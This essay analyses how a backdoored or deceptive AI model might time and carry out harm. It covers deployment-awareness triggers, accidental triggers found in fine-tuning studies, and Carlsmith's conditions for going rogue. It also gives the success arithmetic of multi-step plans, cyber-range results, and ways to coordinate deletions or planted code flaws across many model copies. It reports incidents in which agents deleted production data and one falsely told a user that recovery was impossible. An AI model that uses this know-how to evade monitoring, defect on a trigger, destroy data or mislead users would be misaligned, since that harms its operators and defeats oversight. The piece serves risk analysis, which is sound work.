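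Bronson Schoen replied that this qualification is strong enough to make a separate concept of deployment awareness unnecessary. Schoen co-authored a March 2026 OpenAI study on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how people grade or oversee a task when that information comes from outside the task. He cites a 2023 analysis by Carlsmith that instead distinguishes systems that can both escape human control and reliably recognize a chance to do so from systems that lack at least one of these abilities. A system could escape during training, and a deployed system may still be monitored and subject to retraining.

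Schoen's example is Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where a copy of OpenAI's o3 was running. A later model might know this and infer that a copy of itself will probably run there too. If it has a goal it could advance most easily from inside the laboratory, it might misbehave only when it seems to be there. Researchers could work hard to show that the model can't tell tests from deployment and still miss this behavior, because they never thought to test for "Los Alamos awareness".

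Signs of Los Alamos are good evidence of opportunity but poor evidence of deployment, since a tester can easily write the laboratory's name into a prompt. The reverse is true of the factors of RSA-2048, which are excellent evidence of deployment. The model may only have to notice the name to detect signs of Los Alamos, but it needs knowledge to see why the name matters. It has to know what the laboratory does, that AI companies supply it, that its own developer will probably continue to do so, and how access there would serve its goal.

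The authors mostly agreed with Schoen. They added a note saying that the most important concept depends on which strategies deceptive models turn out to use, and that nobody should assume they can guess this correctly. They still defended their term on practical grounds. Many people have heard of evaluation awareness without having thought about deceptive strategies, and the authors believe the older term alone makes it too easy to imagine the wrong problem.

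OpenAI's study gives Schoen's view some support. During a part of o3's training that rewarded only capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. But the researchers often could not tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an evaluation, because its reasoning used the two words more or less interchangeably. In one test, reasoning about being evaluated became more common as training went on when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but did not increase significantly when a low score would block it. So the reasoning seems to have depended on the consequences of the score as well as on whether the setting looked like a test.

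The same study found little metagaming in actual use. It confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding system inside the company, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. The figures cover only the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not always stay visible there.

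Later in the discussion, Schoen went further and suggested that developers probably don't want a model to do any self-locating reasoning at all. The written reasoning could look much the same whether a model considers its position for a mundane reason or a harmful one, so bad intent would be hard to prove. The authors replied that a capable model will sometimes notice that a situation is real simply because it pays attention to detail. They thought that reasoning about the whole sequence of tests and deployment might be avoidable, but they expected any such restriction to fail eventually, once oversight began to interfere with a model's work and even a well-meaning model had a reason to think about it.

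### Training produces the trigger

The post also allows that a model could come to behave cautiously in doubtful situations without ever forming a plan. *Deployment Awareness*, another version of the post, compares this to weeds that evolve to resemble the crops around them without reasoning about deception. If training penalizes signs of misalignment that people can detect, it favours models whose misalignment they cannot detect, and this could produce such caution.

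The comparison explains good behaviour under observation better than it explains well-timed harm. A weed that escapes the farmer sets seed in the same field, so selection acts on both its disguise and its success. Similarly, the digital organisms that stopped their unwanted behaviour during evaluation went back to reproducing afterwards. An AI model is penalised for misbehaving during training, but nothing comparable rewards it for succeeding at harm after training ends. This kind of selection can make a model behave well when people are watching, but it gives the model no information about when harm would succeed.

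That could change if developers train later models on records of deployment. OpenAI mentions that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and improve their models against them. Over many rounds, the remaining misbehaviour would tend to be the kind nobody catches. But this process selects for harm that is easy to miss, which may well be trivial, and it would take many rounds to produce misbehaviour as well fitted to its surroundings as a weed.

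Accidental triggers, on the other hand, are easy to produce. Earlier research showed that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing the bad examples with harmless ones could confine the bad behaviour to contexts that resembled the bad examples. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

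The researchers deliberately built the fish into this dataset, but ordinary training could create such a link without anyone intending it. Some of the other triggers they found would have been hard to predict. In one experiment, they trained a model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and some of the resulting models also showed the unwanted behaviour when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A strategist would be unlikely to choose this trigger, because it depends on similar wording and has no connection with opportunity, and would have little reason to choose fishing trips either.

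Other accidental triggers do appear where a model can cause damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat data mixed with 20 per cent insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when its instructions asked for output formatted as a Python string, and almost never otherwise. The trigger resembled programming because the bad examples were code, and requests that look like programming are more likely than average to come from somebody who will run the result.

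A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-workers, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, found a more worrying case. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of their tasks had also become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools. Models usually get access to something consequential through tools. In the example at the start, if 1 conversation in 20 involved tools, including every conversation with access, a model that misbehaved only when it had tools would have access in 1 triggered act in 50, instead of 1 in 1,000.

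In that case, tools came to mark a good moment for harm because the developers' safety training covered chat, while the opportunities for harm were elsewhere. Nobody had to know about this connection for it to arise.

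## What carrying out a harmful plan requires

Even when a trigger coincides with an opportunity, the system still has to carry out the harm. It might perform a preset act, a harmful response that it doesn't adjust to what happens, such as deleting every file it can reach. Or it might follow an adaptive plan, revising its many steps as people respond and circumstances change. A preset act can do serious damage even if the system knows little about people or institutions. But gaining something and keeping it usually takes an adaptive plan, because the system has to deal with people who want it back.

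### The parts of an adaptive plan

Suppose an AI system does routine work for an organization and wants lasting control of something the organization owns. Its plan would have about six parts, which require different kinds of knowledge.

| Part of the plan | What the system has to do | Knowledge it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| See the option | Realize that it could take control and that control would be useful | Strategic knowledge and self-knowledge |
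| Judge its chances | Estimate how likely it is to succeed and what follows if it fails | Strategic and technical knowledge, and self-knowledge |
| Choose a time | Find a period when few people would notice or could respond | Situational awareness and strategic knowledge |
| Do the technical steps | Operate software or machines correctly | Technical knowledge |
| Predict responses | Work out who will notice, what they can do and how soon | Strategic knowledge |
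| Notice failure and recover | Tell whether a step worked, and find another way if it didn't | Technical knowledge for machines, strategic knowledge for people |

A domain-restricted AI would be well equipped only to carry out the technical steps and fix them when they fail. It might not even be able to form the plan. A system that knows only chemistry could control a pump and know what each setting does, but it couldn't plan to keep control of the pump against its owners' wishes if it didn't know that pumps have owners.

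A system needs self-knowledge to judge a plan's chances of success, because the same plan may be easy for one system and hopeless for another. A system that overrates its abilities will start plans that it can't finish. Hubinger's experimental models would have been bad at judging their chances, since they made up their numbers when they weighed the risks of defecting.

A trigger helps only a little with timing. The factors of RSA-2048 may show that training is over, but not whether the person who could reverse the system's first step is at work this week. In a plan with many steps, the system must also choose when to take each step that could go badly at the wrong time, and the trigger marks only the first of those moments.

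Prediction is hard partly because people respond to each other as well as to the system. A clerk who spots something odd might ignore it, mention it to a colleague or call the director. The outcome may depend on how busy the colleague is and whether the clerk has raised false alarms before. A system with only technical knowledge could record that the clerk opened a log file, but it would have no basis for guessing what would happen next.

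### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith set out the conditions that an AI system would have to meet before it sought power in ways its developers did not intend, which he calls going rogue. Five of them matter most here:

1. Agentic planning: the system can search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and execute the one it chooses.
2. Planning-driven behaviour: planning actually produces the behaviour in question. A language model might write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting what they will bring about.
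3. Execution coherence: the system sticks to its plan well enough to finish it. Carlsmith compares a system that doesn't to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then fails to go.
4. Consideration of rogue options: the search includes at least one plan for going rogue. The system must understand the world well enough to recognize routes to power and what power would be good for.
5. An adequate time horizon: the system cares about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to break into other computers, however useful they would be.

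A system can understand the world and still not meet the fourth condition. Carlsmith imagines a sociopath who never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour, though he would like the idea if it occurred to him. A system could likewise miss a rogue plan it would have chosen, but Carlsmith is wary of relying on a superintelligent system to keep missing such plans.

He thinks existing AI agents already meet the first three conditions, at least weakly, and finds it harder to tell whether they meet the last two.

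A trigger supplies none of the five requirements, though it can switch on a planning process the system already has. A person could train a system to consider rogue options only after the trigger, but the system must already have learned to recognize those options. Seeing two prime numbers also won't extend a system's goals to next year if those goals cover only the next ten minutes.

Carlsmith adds that going rogue has to look like the better overall choice to the system. This depends on how satisfied it is with its best ordinary option, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how much it wants to avoid trying and failing. His example is an employee who thinks she has an even chance of getting away with stealing about $10 million from her company. If she succeeds, she will have to abandon her normal life and go on the run. Whether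 she tries depends on both how much she likes her job and how much she wants the money.

A trigger can matter by changing a system's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose the system values success at 10, failure at −5 and carrying on with its work at 1, and goes rogue if the expected value of doing so is higher than that of carrying on. (Carlsmith doesn't assume that real systems calculate so strictly.) It will act if it puts its chance of success above 40 per cent. During testing it might put the chance at 20 per cent. When it sees the factors of RSA-2048 and concludes that testing is over, it might raise its estimate to 50 per cent and act.

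But only a system that knows why the end of testing helps it can revise its estimate like this. A system that only has a rule to act when it sees the factors makes no estimate, and it will act whether its real chance is 50 per cent or 1 per cent. So a trigger supplies at most part of the timing, and a system needs situational awareness to use even that part in planning.

Judging the odds matters less for a very powerful system. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic literature on AI risk imagines a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would hardly need to consider what happens if it fails. A weaker system has to find one of the few plans that would work, so a mistake about people or timing is more likely to make it fail.

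### How often a long plan succeeds

Even a system that meets all of these conditions may fail, because a long plan gives it many chances to make a mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. A plan of 50 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, succeeds 7.7 per cent of the time.

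Repair changes this a great deal. If the system notices and repairs a fraction r of its failures, the plan succeeds with probability

(p + (1 − p) × r)ⁿ.

With r at 80 per cent, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the whole plan succeeds 60.5 per cent of the time. The system is no better at getting a step right the first time, but it is nearly eight times as likely to finish the plan as it would be with r at zero.

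To repair a step, a system must first notice that it failed. This is often easy with machines, because a program stops with an error message or a file is missing, but it is harder with people. Suppose the system sends a manager a request and gets no reply. She may be on holiday, undecided, or asking the security department about the message. Waiting is probably right in the first case and a reminder might help in the second, but a reminder would make things worse in the third. To decide whether to wait or send a reminder, the system needs strategic knowledge about how managers in that kind of organization usually behave and about this manager in particular.

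When an attempt fails, a person who turned down a strange request remembers it and may tell others, whereas a program that rejects one input will generally treat the next as if nothing had happened.

A few steps that depend on people can cancel nearly all the benefit of good technical repair. Suppose 10 of the 50 steps depend on people, and the system repairs 80 per cent of failures in the other 40 but none in these 10. The plan's chance of success falls from 60.5 to 40 per cent. If the system also gets each of those 10 steps right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 7.2 per cent, slightly lower than if it got every step right 95 per cent of the time and repaired nothing.

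These figures hold only if steps succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely in a real plan. Suppose half of all organizations are careless, so that each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and half are watchful, so that each succeeds 91 per cent of the time. The average is still 95 per cent, but a plan of 50 steps now succeeds about 31 per cent of the time instead of 7.7 per cent. Almost all of the successes come from the careless organizations. A system that could tell the two kinds apart in advance would do much better still, but that takes strategic knowledge.

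Dependence can also make a plan less likely to succeed. The system described earlier repairs 80 per cent of its failures. If half of those repairs come too late, because somebody has already noticed the failure and stopped the plan, each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and the plan succeeds 22 per cent of the time.

Ten independent tries at a plan with a 7.7 per cent chance of succeeding would give a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the first failure alerts people, the next nine tries are harder. A system that could try in ten unconnected places at once, before word spread, would come closer to the 55 per cent.

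### Tests of technical skill

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from human time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Neither figure measures how long a model can work alone, and neither is related to Carlsmith's time horizon, which is how far into the future a system's goals extend.

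The two horizons can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, on METR's original set of tasks.

If the model ran the same independent risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes, though noisy, suggests that failure depends heavily on which task the model gets, not just its length. METR saw the same pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped only with the last third. If a plan contains one step of a kind the model always fails,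 the plan will fail however reliable the model is on the other steps, unless the model can find a way around that step.

The measure is less reliable for the best models. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

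Time horizons measure technical competence almost exclusively. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the answer is right. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require the model to economize on a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A harmful plan against people who resist would usually involve all three.

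Models do worse on work that more closely resembles a real job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 35 per cent at launching them.

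Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates both what AI can do on real work and how fast it is improving. AI does seem less capable on real work than the chart suggests, and METR itself says that agents do worse on messier tasks. But success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the OpenAI figures are weak evidence that this gap will protect anyone for long.

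Tests of computer intrusion come closer to a harmful plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

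If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, these results would mean that Mythos Preview completed each step 98.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 96.3 per cent, counting a repaired mistake as a success. A difference of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate of the whole attack. On a shorter range of 7 steps, which simulated an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, which would mean 84 per cent per step on the same assumptions. Steps clearly vary a lot in difficulty, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how hard a plan is.

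AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no route its designers had deliberately left open. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168. A model with a true success rate of only 80 per cent could plausibly succeed 12 times out of 12, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the improvement is large.

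Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned in different places, and building or repairing their own tools. In doing so, they noticed failures and recovered from them on steps that depend on machines. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges. The 80 per cent repair rate assumed for technical steps in the arithmetic above no longer looks generous for the best models.

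Zero Energy leaves out most of the other parts of a plan. AISI gave the models their objective, so they did not have to notice the option themselves or decide whether to take it. They had no reason to wait for a better moment. The network had automated defences, but no security staff responded to the intrusion and no real employees used the systems. A configuration error also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

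Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An organization with nobody watching its network would present few obstacles that the models haven't already overcome in simulation. A model's lack of strategic knowledge might matter there only after the break-in, when it had to keep or use what it had taken.

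### Tests of skill with people

The strongest evidence that AI systems can influence people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

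The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

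In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect strongly, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI seems to have won by drawing on many facts and delivering them quickly. There was no sign that it understood its listeners better than the humans did. The researchers had also chosen the strategy and written it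 into the AI's instructions.

Persuasion of this kind is only a small part of strategic competence. To carry out an adaptive plan, a system must also know whom to persuade, what that person has the power to do, and who might talk them out of it afterwards. The participants were strangers who had agreed to take part and had little to lose by changing their minds. If a plan depended on persuading three particular opponents, and each had a 48 per cent chance of being persuaded, it would succeed 11 per cent of the time. A system that could approach hundreds of people and needed to persuade only a few would be far more likely to succeed.

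When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the same people had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasion like this could work for a plan that needs someone's agreement for an afternoon. If the plan needed it for a year, the AI would have to keep persuading the person, who would have more chances to become suspicious.

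Tests in which an AI runs a business cover more of the abilities a plan requires, because the system has to choose its own steps over a long period, deal with suppliers and customers, and handle the consequences of its mistakes. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, models ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task was simple, and the better models made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went badly wrong after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. These failures were unrelated to when the model's working memory filled up. They look like failures to carry out a plan coherently and repair mistakes, and they happened even though no one was working against the model.

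In Project Vend, also in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold some goods below cost. When an employee questioned whether a staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. Claude recognized the mistake once someone described it but failed to stick to the correction as customers kept asking for discounts.

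Both results concern models that are now well out of date. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score so far on a harder version of Vending-Bench, and that it had misled customers for profit by promising refunds it never paid. Customers had been able to talk one of its predecessors into giving away its stock. Simulated customers are, however, much easier to deceive than real ones, who can complain to a bank.

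Judgement still seems to lag behind technical skill. METR's latest update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks with no automatic check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Although these tasks don't directly test knowledge of people, they resemble the judgements a system has to make without quick feedback in an adaptive plan, such as whether its chances are good enough to begin.

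## Harmful acts that need little knowledge of people or institutions

An AI system that deletes a database doesn't have to predict how the owners will respond, because the deletion is finished by the time they notice. Many other preset acts are similar, and some can do serious damage. These acts differ in what the system must know and in what other people must do before harm follows.

### Four preset acts

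In the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger mentions SQL injection as one of the flaws that the Sleeper Agents models put into code. Many websites look up a customer by placing whatever a visitor types inside a database command. If the program doesn't keep the visitor's text separate from the rest of the command, a visitor can type a fragment of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Writing this flaw requires knowing the safe and unsafe ways to write a few lines of code and choosing the unsafe one, but it doesn't require knowing who runs the website or what they keep in the database.

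The flaw causes harm only if a developer accepts the code, an organization deploys it, and an attacker finds the flaw and wants something it gives access to. The attacker supplies the strategic knowledge that the system lacks, such as which records are worth stealing and who would pay for them.

A wrong answer in a critical calculation also does no harm until somebody relies on it. Suppose an engineering system calculates how deep a wooden beam should be. The bending strength of a rectangular beam grows with the square of its depth, so a beam that is 20 per cent too shallow has 64 per cent of the intended strength. If the engineers wanted a beam 1.5 times as strong as the load requires, this one is only 0.96 times as strong and could fail under the full load. If they wanted it twice as strong, it is still 28 per cent stronger than the load requires.

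A system trained only on engineering could choose an error just large enough to exceed a design's safety margins, because safety margins are part of engineering. But it would have no model of the people who check its work, so it could not predict whether a second engineer would check the calculation, or how carefully. A larger error would be more dangerous but also easier to spot, and the system could only guess how large an error the checkers would miss.

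A system can run a destructive command, such as one that erases a disk, without anyone's help. It has to be able to produce the command and have permission to run it. Other people become involved only afterwards, when they try to restore what the command destroyed.

Refusing to work requires the least knowledge, since the system just stops. Nobody else has to act, but the refusal does harm only if people already depend on the system. Customers of a translation service can switch to another one, but if a system that dispatches ambulances stops, people may die within the hour. A refusal is also obvious, so people start looking for a substitute immediately, and most of the damage ends when they find one.

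Preset acts and adaptive plans can each have a simple trigger or one that takes judgement to check, such as the system being in real use.

| | Preset act | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | The system sees the factors of RSA-2048 and deletes every file it can reach. It needs to know how to multiply and how to delete files. | The system sees the factors and begins a months-long effort to take over a company's servers and keep them. It needs technical, strategic and self-knowledge to carry out the plan, though not to check the trigger. |
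| Judgement-based trigger | The system concludes that it is in real use at a bank and puts a flaw into payment software. It needs situational awareness to reach that conclusion and technical knowledge to write the flaw. | The system concludes that its overseers are distracted, gathers access to accounts, and changes course as staff respond. It needs situational awareness and strategic knowledge from start to finish. |

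If a domain-restricted AI saw the factors, it could delete files without learning anything new. The other three examples require knowledge that such a system is meant to lack.

### Damage by AI agents in a single step

On several occasions, AI agents have destroyed data in a single step. The cases below show how much damage an agent can do without a plan for dealing with the people affected, although none involved a known trigger and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to do harm.

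In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials in a test environment, then deleted the database and its attached backups with a single request to the hosting company. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that rental businesses temporarily lost access to their customer records and bookings. Three months of reservations seemed lost until the founder, Jer Crane, confirmed two days after the incident that the data was back.

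An agent from the software company Replit did something similar in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that during a freeze on all changes, it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data by hand, although the agent had told him that restoring it would not work. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent. A system acting to prevent recovery might make the same false statement deliberately, but it would need some idea of what the user was likely to try next.

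In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 working files while rebuilding a test copy of a project. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which protected the junctions at one level but not the folders nested below them. The deletion took 103 seconds and also destroyed the project's version history. The developer had no outside copy. The only evidence is the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

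The most expensive loss may be the finished edit of a whole season of the Swedish television series *The Challenge Sverige*, although AI's role is disputed. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* relays a newspaper report that an agent erased the edit weeks before broadcast. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system but did not entirely rule out AI. The raw footage survived, but recutting it will take hundreds of people and has delayed the show from November 2026 to 2027.

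A law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to update the page numbers in the notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered them from Dropbox.

How long the damage lasted seems to have depended mostly on whether a usable copy survived, and little on how well the agents understood people. A triggered system with only technical knowledge could do at least as much damage, and probably more, because it could look for backups before deleting anything. Finding a backup on a network is a technical problem, but a copy on a disk in somebody's safe is much better protected, because destroying it would require knowing that it exists and getting a person to fetch it.

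The public record is too thin to show how often such incidents happen. The company Manifold Security lists 59 reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24 per cent of them came with a full account of the root cause. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has 30 incidents since 2022. Both lists include computer intrusions as well as deletions, and they presumably use different criteria. Companies have little reason to publicize a deletion they manage to reverse, so the true number is probably higher.

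### Position in place of knowledge

An outsider who wanted to destroy PocketOS's database would have had to find out who controlled it, then trick that person or break in. The agent skipped this because it could use an access token, a string that works like a password. SC Media describes the token as broadly scoped, meaning it allowed many kinds of action. People had already made the decisions about trust that an outsider would have had to influence.

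Another example is a disputed outage at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said that the interruption affected one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

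Both accounts could be partly right, since the agent may have chosen the deletion while the misconfigured controls made it possible. Amazon also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. If so, the damage did not depend on how much the agent understood. Amazon gave a similar explanation for an incident in its online store that involved AI tools, saying its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

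A system that defects only on a trigger can gain a powerful position without planning to, because it may work well for years and people tend to give more access to systems that have worked well. A system that knows only chemistry could still end up in charge of a factory's pumps because the owners found it reliable. When it saw its trigger, it could run every pump above its safe pressure. Whether this caused an explosion would depend on the pressure relief valves, not on what the system knew about people.

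This advantage has a time limit because developers often replace their models within a year or two, and the factors of RSA-2048 may not appear for decades. A model waiting for them could gain a great deal of access and be retired without ever using it. Systems built into industrial equipment might stay in use longer.

Developers and users can also make such acts harder to carry out. After Lemkin's data was deleted, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, Fortune reports. Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. A reviewer restores some of the need for strategic knowledge, because the system has to give a reason that the reviewer will accept. A system without a model of people might still get past a careless reviewer by submitting the harmful change as routine work.

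### Numbers in place of planning

Many copies of a model can respond to the same public event without communicating. Suppose each of 100,000 copies of a coding model inserts one flaw into its code when it learns that someone has published the factors of RSA-2048. If 1 per cent of the flawed code goes into use, working software will contain 1,000 of these flaws, although no copy planned anything beyond its own few lines.

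The flaws do harm only if somebody exploits them. If attackers find and use 5 per cent of them before the owners fix them, there are 50 break-ins. Copies of one model would probably write similar flaws, so an attacker could reuse one method in many places, and a defender who found one flaw would know what to search for elsewhere.

Acting at the same time matters more when people notice the harm immediately. Suppose the 100,000 copies delete files instead of writing flaws, and 1 per cent of them can reach something important. If they all act on the same day, they destroy something important in 1,000 places. If each copy instead acts at a random time during a year, the first deletion comes after about five minutes on average. If the developers withdraw the model one day after that deletion, roughly 274 more copies act before the withdrawal, and only about three of them reach anything important.

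Simultaneous deletions would also make recovery harder. PocketOS could ask its hosting company for help as one customer with an urgent problem, but a thousand customers asking at once would compete for the same engineers.

However, the copies can act together only if they learn of the event at about the same time. Copies that could search the internet, as Hubinger suggests, might all find the factors within a day if each searched daily. Copies that had to wait for a user to paste the factors into a conversation would find out much more slowly. If 1 copy in 10,000 saw them each day, about 10 would act on the first day, and there would be about a 1 in 10 chance that any of them reached something important. The developers would then have time to withdraw the rest.

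A stated date would coordinate the copies better than the factorization, but testers can easily fake a date. Searching for the factors every day would give the copies both good timing and a trigger that testers cannot fake, but 100,000 copies repeatedly looking up the same number would leave a strange pattern in the search records. A system that knew nothing about how people monitor it would have no reason to make the searches less conspicuous.

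### How much harm preset acts can do

Hubinger doubted that planted code flaws could threaten humanity's survival, but he was considering an attack on one rival organization, which leaves open what would happen if thousands of organizations had flaws at once. Even then, the flaws would mostly lead to separate thefts and interruptions unless somebody used them for a common purpose. Owners would repair their software while the attacks continued, and the system that wrote the flaws would do nothing to stop the repairs.

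People could provide that common purpose. A state intelligence agency might have an AI system that is extremely good at computer intrusion but makes no plans of its own. The agency's staff could decide which governments to target, when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Together, the staff and the system could seize power much as an autonomous system would. This threat might also arrive sooner than an autonomous one, if AI systems become very good at carrying out tasks before they become good at planning.

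Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is an early example that did not involve AI. It worked without any understanding of Iranian politics or the people who ran the centrifuges. Its makers spent years on planning and intelligence work and built the results into the attack.

The people and the system together still have all the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith considers necessary, so strategic knowledge is still needed. It matters that people hold this knowledge, because they have to communicate and move money, which investigators can detect, and each person can direct only a limited number of systems. However, keeping that knowledge from the system would do nothing to stop them.

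The argument applies more strongly to a person who planted the trigger than to a criminal who happens to find a flaw. The person who planted it could know what kind of flaw to look for and when it will appear, and could use the few most important flaws as steps in an adaptive plan, while the criminal would probably steal whatever was within reach. Training can also produce triggers by accident, in which case nobody may be ready to use the flaws when they appear.

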